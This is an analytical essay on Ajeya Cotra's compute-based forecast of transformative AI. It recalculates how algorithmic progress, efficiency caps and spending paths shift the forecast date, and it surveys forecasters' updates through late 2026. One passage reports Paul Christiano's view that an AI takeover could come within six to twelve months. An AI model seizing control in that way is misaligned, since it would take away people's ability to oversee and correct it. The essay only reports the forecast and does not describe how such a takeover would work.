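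Crox also drew up scenarios, outside the interactive model, in which growth slows as costs rise. Full automation came in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one and around 2035 in the conservative one, and Crox gave 2030 as the mean. The conservative scenario sets algorithmic progress at only 1.5× a year, in response to the criticism that Epoch AI's estimate confuses cheaper versions of existing abilities with progress at the frontier. Alexander reports that Epoch AI's numbers move Davidson's model to 2030, but he doesn't mention that this result also depends on a lower compute requirement. The growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034.

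### Two figures for the forecast growth rate

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but Crox's figure for Davidson's model is 2.5×. The two figures include nearly the same rate of algorithmic progress and differ mainly in the growth of physical compute.

In Davidson's original inputs, world output grows 3 percent a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19 percent, and the share of chips used for the largest training run grows about 55 percent. Together they increase physical compute about 1.9-fold a year. Software research grows 18 percent plus population growth, which raises efficiency about 1.25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a little under 2.4×, and slow improvement in chips accounts for the rest of Crox's 2.5×. Alexander puts forecast algorithmic progress at 30 percent a year, so dividing his 3.6 by 1.3 leaves about 2.77× for physical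 compute.

The two figures may also describe different years. Cotra expected some company to have spent at least $20 million on a training run by the end of 2020 and $1 billion by 2025. With cheaper chips and algorithmic progress of 1.3× a year, effective compute would have grown roughly fourfold a year over that period. After 2025, with spending doubling every two years, growth would slow to 2.4× a year. Davidson also expected a slowdown, from 5× a year (0.7 OOM) to 2.5× (0.4 OOM), because the largest training run could not keep taking a rising share of the world's chips.

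The measured rates differ less. Crox's 12× is the product of 4× for physical compute and 3× for algorithms, while Alexander's figures are 3.6× and 3.0×, for a product of about 10.7×. Alexander's figure for measured growth in physical compute happens to equal his figure for forecast growth in effective compute.

### A worked example with constant growth

A simple calculation can separate the algorithmic correction from the others. It is illustrative arithmetic and does not come from Cotra's or Davidson's model. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and Cotra's medium-horizon median was 3 × 10^34, so the gap in 2020 was 11 OOM. With physical compute growing 2.77× a year and algorithmic efficiency 1.3×, the time needed to close it is

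11 / (log₁₀ 2.77 + log₁₀ 1.3) = 11 / (0.442 + 0.114) = 19.8 years.

The table shows the number of years at other rates, with and without Cotra's cap of 3 OOM for this anchor. Patel and Han measured the 1.57× rate, which is the combined gain from better model recipes and data. The 2.23× rate is the first estimate by Gundlach's team of all gains over LSTMs.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Compute 2.77×, no cap | Compute 2.77×, cap | Compute 3.6×, no cap | Compute 3.6×, cap |
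|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 1.57× | 17.2 | 18.1 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 2.23× | 13.9 | 18.1 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| 3.0× | 12.0 | 18.1 | 10.6 | 14.4 |

Without the cap, correcting only the algorithmic rate brings the date forward by almost eight years if the rate is 3.0× a year, or about six years if it is 2.23×. Correcting only physical compute brings the date forward by a little over three years.

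With the cap, the same algorithmic correction changes the date by less than two years. Algorithms improving at 3.0× a year reach their 3 OOM cap in a little over six years, and growth in physical compute has to supply the other 8 OOM, which takes 18.1 years. At 2.23× a year, algorithms reach the cap after nearly nine years, and the date is the same. Any halving time shorter than about 22 months gives 18.1 years, so the capped date is the same whether the true figure is eight months or 16.

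The cap also reverses which correction matters more. Without the cap, making both corrections shortens the timeline by 9.1 years. Averaged over the two orders in which the corrections can be made, 6.8 of those years come from algorithms and 2.3 from physical compute. With the cap, the total is 5.4 years, with 1.9 from algorithms and 3.5 from physical compute.

The contrast is stronger with Crox's 2.5× as the original forecast. Physical compute grows only 1.92× a year, and closing the gap takes 27.6 years without the cap. Raising algorithmic progress to 3.0× cuts this to 14.5 years. With the cap, closing the gap takes 28.2 years at either algorithmic rate, because even the slower rate reaches the 3 OOM cap before physical compute has grown enough to close the rest of the gap.

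### Allowing for Cotra's spending path

Spending in Cotra's model grows much more slowly after about 2040, so an algorithmic gain late in the forecast shortens the wait by more years than an equal gain early on.

Her published inputs are enough for a rough reconstruction. In her 2020 version, a developer can spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025, and a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches about $200 billion in 2040, and grows by 3 percent a year after that. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years. Together, these trends raise the largest affordable run from 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to about 5 × 10^30 in 2040.

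The next table shows the year in which that run first matches the median requirement for four of her anchors, which have a combined weight of 75 percent. Algorithmic progress starts in 2020 in every case.

| Anchor | Cotra's halving time and cap | 8 months, same cap | 8 months, no cap | 2.23× a year, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2034 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2043 | 2039 | 2031 | 2033 |
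| Medium horizon | 2046 | 2046 | 2033 | 2035 |
| Long horizon | 2065 | 2065 | 2038 | 2041 |

Shortening the halving time to eight months makes no difference to the date on the medium- and long-horizon anchors unless the cap is also removed. The medium-horizon requirement stops falling in 2040 at Cotra's rate and in 2026 at the faster rate, but in both cases the training run is too expensive until about 2046. Removing the cap brings the date forward by 13 years on the medium-horizon anchor and by 27 years on the long-horizon one.

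These results do not depend much on the exact inputs. If spending doubles every 2.5 years, as in Hadshar's table, the medium-horizon date is still about 2046 with either halving time. Using Cotra's 2022 figure for FLOP per dollar, which was almost ten times her 2020 figure, moves the date to between 2039 and 2040, and the two halving times give dates only a few months apart.

The medians leave out some of the effect of faster progress. Cotra gave each anchor a wide distribution, and if TAI needs much less compute than the median, it becomes affordable before algorithms reach the cap. For example, if the medium-horizon requirement in 2020 was 3 × 10^31 FLOP, a thousandth of the median, faster progress moves the date from 2035 to 2032 even with the cap in place. Correcting the halving time alone would have raised Cotra's probability for the early 2030s somewhat but barely changed the later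 part of the forecast.

### Whether the caps should stay

A forecaster who adopts a fast rate of algorithmic progress has good reason to also raise the caps. At 3× a year from 2020, algorithms would have reached the medium-horizon cap of 3 OOM by the spring of 2026. Progress appears to have continued since then. The loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen faster since early 2026, although larger training runs may explain part of that. If 3× is the right rate for TAI as well as for language models, progress has already exceeded the cap.

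The case against the caps is weaker at slower rates. At 1.57× a year, algorithms would have gained about 1.2 OOM by 2026, well within every cap Cotra set. Anyone who prefers that rate, because it comes from a controlled experiment or leaves out catch-up by smaller models, has no comparable evidence against the caps. So the larger the error in the halving time, the larger the error in the caps is likely to be.

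In the constant-growth example with physical compute at 2.77× and algorithms at 3.0×, each additional OOM in the cap brings the date forward by about 2.3 years. A cap of 4 OOM gives 15.8 years, and a cap of 5 OOM gives 13.6. Above about 5.7 OOM, raising the cap further has no effect, because the gap closes before the cap is reached.

The human brain suggests there is room for a higher cap. Cotra's estimate of the computation it performs by age 32 is less than a ten-millionth of the capped medium-horizon requirement. However, evolution shaped the brain before it starts learning, and researchers may not find an equally efficient method this century. Rapid early progress can also slow. A commenter on *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* gives the example of compilers, which improved quickly at first but now take 20 to 50 years to double the efficiency of the programs they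 produce.

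## Competing explanations of the shift to shorter timelines

Cotra moved her median date for TAI from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022 (Stein-Perlman, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, 2022). Ho and colleagues published their estimate 19 months later that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves every eight months. The first large change in the best-known compute-based forecast therefore came before most of the evidence that the forecast assumed too slow a rate of algorithmic progress.

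Other forecasters have shortened their timelines since then, some as recently as November 2026. Faster algorithmic progress could have led them to do so directly, by changing an input to a timeline model, or indirectly, by producing better AI systems than they had expected.

### Dates for different milestones

Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that TAI would make economic growth ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. By 2026 she was using other milestones. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she defines AI research parity as the first point when removing the AIs would slow AI research more than removing all the people. She roughly estimates that parity will arrive around 2030. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that in the early 2030s AI would probably beat the best human experts at every kind of remote work.

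Cotra's latest statement is more dramatic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she wrote in November that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds, though this is not a median estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates. The institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

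| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | AI that makes growth ten times faster | 2050 |
| Cotra | 2022 | TAI, with automated AI research as a sufficient first step | 2040 |
| Cotra | 2026 | AI research parity | About 2030 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
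| Superforecaster panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |

The panel's milestone is demanding because it covers every such occupation. An AI that could do most AI research but only mediocre legal work would not meet it, though it might set off the changes Cotra had in mind. The milestone is easier than her original one in another way, because it requires no effect on the economy. Ten times faster growth would probably also require machines that can build factories and power plants.

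The panel's dates also assume that the milestone arrives by 2100. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model gave TAI a 78 percent chance of arriving by then, so her median on the same assumption is the year her probability reached 39 percent, about 2046. The panel's 2026 dates were therefore a little later than the model's, although they were for a different milestone. People who work on AI forecasting have moved to shorter timelines, but the panel had not done so as of May 2026.

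Loose definitions can also make people appear to agree. Cotra described a conference panel at which about seven of ten speakers thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she pressed some of them, they fell back on a much weaker definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they thought more or less existed already. She writes on her blog that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

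### The case for a single wrong input

In his February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that Cotra forecast spending and compute prices well but expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30 percent a year, when it grew 200 percent. He concludes that correcting this input alone would have brought her forecast date very close to the current range of the late 2020s to the 2040s.

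An estimate can easily fall within that range. Cotra's 2022 median of 2040 does, and she reached it without citing any new measurement of algorithmic progress. Crox's re-run, which Alexander also cites, produced a date of 2030 only because Crox lowered the compute requirement as well.

He compared only the yearly growth of the inputs, which would not reveal an error in a starting value. Cotra concluded in 2022 that a dollar had bought almost ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed. Correcting this makes the medium-horizon date about six years earlier, while a shorter halving time does not change the date unless the cap also rises.

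Alexander attributes the error in estimating algorithmic progress to the choice of AlexNet's accuracy as the target, which he considers easy to reach. But the tenfold variation with difficulty that he cites is probably an artifact of Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model, which gives a fast rate of progress even at AlexNet's accuracy. The target's easiness therefore does not explain the slow rate that Hernandez and Brown found.

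Language models may have improved faster than image classifiers. If so, Alexander could be right about the size of the error but wrong about its cause.

A better reading of the 2020 evidence would have removed only part of the error. In the comments on his post, Alexander says that Cotra's date would have been far too late even if she had adjusted the image-recognition figure towards faster progress. The example of an 11 OOM gap with constant, uncapped growth gives this some support. Closing the gap takes 19.8 years if algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, 16.5 years at the measured 16-month halving time and 12 years at 3× a year. Using the measured rate unchanged would therefore have closed less than half of the difference between the slowest and fastest cases. To close the rest, Cotra would have had to trust the much faster but scattered results for translation and games.

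#### Whether the anchors cancel out

Alexander thinks the compute anchors mattered little. He says the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that the model's date barely changes if one keeps only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days. He adds that the choice of horizon makes little difference when AI has twelve orders of magnitude to cross.

Cotra's median estimates of training compute for the short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. On her original inputs, training at the short-horizon median becomes affordable in 2035 and at the long-horizon median in 2065. Removing weight from the anchors leaves the forecast date unchanged only if the weight comes evenly from both ends of the range. A forecaster who shifts weight toward the anchors that require less compute gets a much earlier date, even if the rate of algorithmic progress stays the same.

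Alexander also considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are now working through tasks that take hours. This confuses two kinds of horizon: METR measures how long a task a trained model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon length concerns feedback during training. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do hours of programming, then short-horizon training achieves more than many people expected. Developers have also trained recent models by rewarding success on longer tasks, so the evidence is mixed, but it favours the short-horizon anchor, which requires less compute.

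### The reasons Cotra gave in 2022

In her update, Cotra put the chance of TAI at 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Two years earlier, she had put the chance by 2036 at about 15 percent. She listed seven reasons for the change, roughly in order of importance.

The most important reason for her shorter timelines was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of developing AI, because the resulting systems could then help automate the rest. For example, if people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, automated AI developers that made the field ten times as fast would reduce that to one year. The lower bar reduced her estimates of the model's size and training horizon.

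The change of definition came with a prediction that the original milestone would follow soon after the new one. The prediction depends on how much research speeds up when labour becomes plentiful. One reader objected that compute is a major bottleneck for AI research, especially for work on the largest models, and that automated researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

The next two reasons concerned the anchors. Cotra had thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which seemed to require training on long tasks. She had seen little evidence that such training was becoming less compute-intensive, but she now doubted that the first transformative models would need it. Programming offers plenty of training data and quick feedback, so a model could speed up AI research without learning unfamiliar skills efficiently. She also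 gave substantial weight to a new anchor based on scaling language models to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for her old short-horizon anchor, which lowers the compute requirement by a further 1.5 orders of magnitude.

Cotra's fourth reason for the shift involved algorithmic progress. She said that she had not put much thought into her trends for algorithms, hardware and spending. She argued that profitable AI products would probably attract more investment in research, and early AI systems might do some of that research themselves, so progress could be faster than the old trends implied. This argument did not rely on evidence that past progress had been faster than she had assumed. A reader who had heard that newer data suggested a doubling time of one year asked whether she still expected algorithmic efficiency to double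 every two and a half years.

Another reason was that deep learning had continued to improve with scale. This slightly raised her confidence in the method, which she had already given an 80 percent chance of working. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters predicted, but she was unsure how much weight to give this. She listed the correction to the price of compute last, yet it had a large effect on the medium-horizon date, which suggests that the order of her list is a poor guide to how much each change affects the model's results.

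Cotra also gave reasons for longer timelines, including possible regulation and the very large investments TAI would need. Readers found it odd that the Chinchilla result lengthened timelines in her model, since it showed a more efficient way to train models. It had this effect because she had fixed the number of parameters by comparison with the brain. A forecaster who fixed the level of performance instead would have concluded that the result shortened timelines.

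Her stated reasons did not include a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress. According to a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's discussion, she attributed most of the changes to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people". Her account is a weaker guide to why other forecasters changed their minds, because they did so later and had more evidence.

### Observed abilities and faster research

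Since 2022, forecasters have often cited the performance of new models as their reason for shortening timelines. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Less than two months later, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours on this measure, up from about five for the previous version. The 95 percent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. She still concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

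Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives similar reasons in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. Successive models had beaten his expectations, and AI systems had completed easily checked software projects that would take people months or years. He had expected models to manage tasks about four times as long when the results were easy to check, but the factor now looked closer to 20. He also expected a large increase in training compute during 2026. He does not list a new estimate of training efficiency among his reasons.

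Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened his timelines twice within a year. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August he gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. By November he and his colleagues all expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

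The November change followed a METR report on Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Alexander had written in February that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have effects, but by November that was no longer a safe assumption.

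In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson also updated strongly towards shorter timelines, because AI was speeding up research more than he had expected and its contribution was growing faster. Mowshowitz collected other reactions, including those of many sceptics, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, whose reading of older evidence had informed Cotra's halving times, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months.

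These forecasters were responding partly to algorithmic progress, even when they did not name it. Better training methods and data helped produce the AI models that surprised them, and automated research should lead to further improvements. But a timeline model with a constant halving time, however short, would not have predicted the change in November. To represent that change, a model needs to link AI's abilities to the speed of research, as Davidson's 2023 model did but Cotra's 2020 model did not.

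#### Why an early date would not identify the error

If TAI arrives early, either it required less compute than Cotra thought or algorithms reduced the requirement faster. The date alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose, for example, that a training run of 10^27 FLOP produces TAI in 2027. The table shows how much compute that run would have taken with 2020 methods, assuming a constant rate of algorithmic progress and no cap on efficiency gains.

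| Algorithmic gain per year | Equivalent compute at 2020 efficiency (FLOP) | Position among Cotra's medians |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 2 × 10^28 | Near lifetime (10^28) |
| 3× | 2 × 10^30 | Below short horizon (10^31) |
| 6× | 3 × 10^32 | Between short horizon and genome |
| 10× | 10^34 | Between genome and medium horizon (3 × 10^34) |

If algorithmic efficiency improved 10× a year, Cotra's medium-horizon requirement would be nearly right, and the halving time and cap would explain most of her error. At 3× a year, the run would fall more than four orders of magnitude short of that requirement. She would then also have overestimated how much compute TAI needs, and her 2022 update's lower bar for TAI and anchors requiring less compute would be a large part of the correction. The explanation for an early arrival therefore depends on the same disputed measurements as the halving time.

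### The case against the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued against the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He did not believe that quantities from biology could show how much compute an unknown kind of AI would need. By Alexander's account, he also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. On this view, TAI would come sooner than Cotra expected, either because deep learning worked quickly or because something replaced it.

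Alexander accepts that this reasoning pointed in the right direction, though the new paradigm has not appeared. But the reasoning gave no date, and it would have fit TAI arriving in 2030 as well as in 2045. It is stronger evidence that Cotra's median was too late than that a compute model could not have produced an earlier median.

A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong defends Yudkowsky by contrasting Cotra's model with a rough estimate of the number of car dealerships in a country. Multiplying five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, usually gives a result within a factor of five because the errors partly cancel. That works only for quantities the estimator roughly understands, and Cotra's horizon length alone ranged over nine orders of magnitude. The reply also rejects the idea that the extreme anchors can safely cancel out. It gives the example of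 an economist whose growth forecasts include the return of Christ at one end and a gift of alien technology at the other. Even if the average looked sensible, readers would doubt the rest of the economist's work.

The comparison is deliberately absurd, and it leaves out how exponential growth limits the effect of errors in the compute requirement on the forecast date. An error of three OOM, a factor of a thousand, moves the date by about 5.4 years if effective compute grows 3.6× a year, and by about three years if it grows 10.7×. A forecaster can therefore make an error that large and still get a useful date. This does not help if 2020 methods could never have produced TAI at any affordable scale, which was closer to Yudkowsky's worry.

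The two sides also disagree about reasoning models. According to the LessWrong reply, these are the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted, because progress sped up even though GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4. Alexander considers them a smaller shift in something Cotra was not measuring. A commenter on the reply agrees with him, arguing that extra compute per answer soon costs more than hiring a person. Reasoning has clearly mattered for abilities since 2024, but Cotra had already concluded in 2022 that the date in her forecast was too late.

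#### Whether another input would have changed instead

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's forecast in advance. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted some other input until the result sounded reasonable again. The commenter attributed this to the motivated reasoning that most people engage in, not to deception. If so, we can learn little about what she would have forecast by correcting one input afterward.

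Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose the algorithmic input, because only one study of it existed, and that her other inputs were mostly right. She had more freedom than that, since she also knew of Grace's older study and said the adjustment left massive room for judgement. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update had changed several other inputs and moved the date a decade earlier. In 2020, a reasonable version of the model could evidently have given a much earlier date.

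That shows Cotra had room to adjust the result, but it is weak evidence that she did. She published aggressive inputs that gave a 45 percent chance of TAI by 2036, which would be a strange choice if she wanted to hide that possibility. The commenter also conceded that her update came before ChatGPT, which shifted general opinion much more. Cotra named pressures in both directions. A large change of mind might make her earlier work look unreasonable, but most of her friends already expected TAI soon, and she heard constant criticism that her timelines were too long and very little that they were too short.

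### Two dates from one spreadsheet

Kokotajlo recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought most accurate and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, its users should admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe and that his own intuitions still play a central part.

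He had once compared Cotra's framework to climate scientists' models, and thought that everyone should base their timelines on some version of it. Someone who believed that data was the real bottleneck, for example, could enter a much higher compute requirement and a different rate of improvement. This flexibility also supports Yudkowsky's complaint, because a framework that can fit almost any view of AI is a weak test of those views. Two people with different dates could still use the spreadsheet to find the inputs on which they disagreed.

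Kokotajlo mainly disagreed with Cotra about how much compute TAI would have needed with the methods of 2020. His estimate was substantially lower than hers. He also worried that the requirement might fall faster than she projected. His recollection of the 2030 figure is informal, and he did not say how far each change moved the date. Still, his recollection counts against the claim that the model's structure forced a late forecast, and against the idea that algorithmic progress was the only input a critic in 2020 had reason to change.
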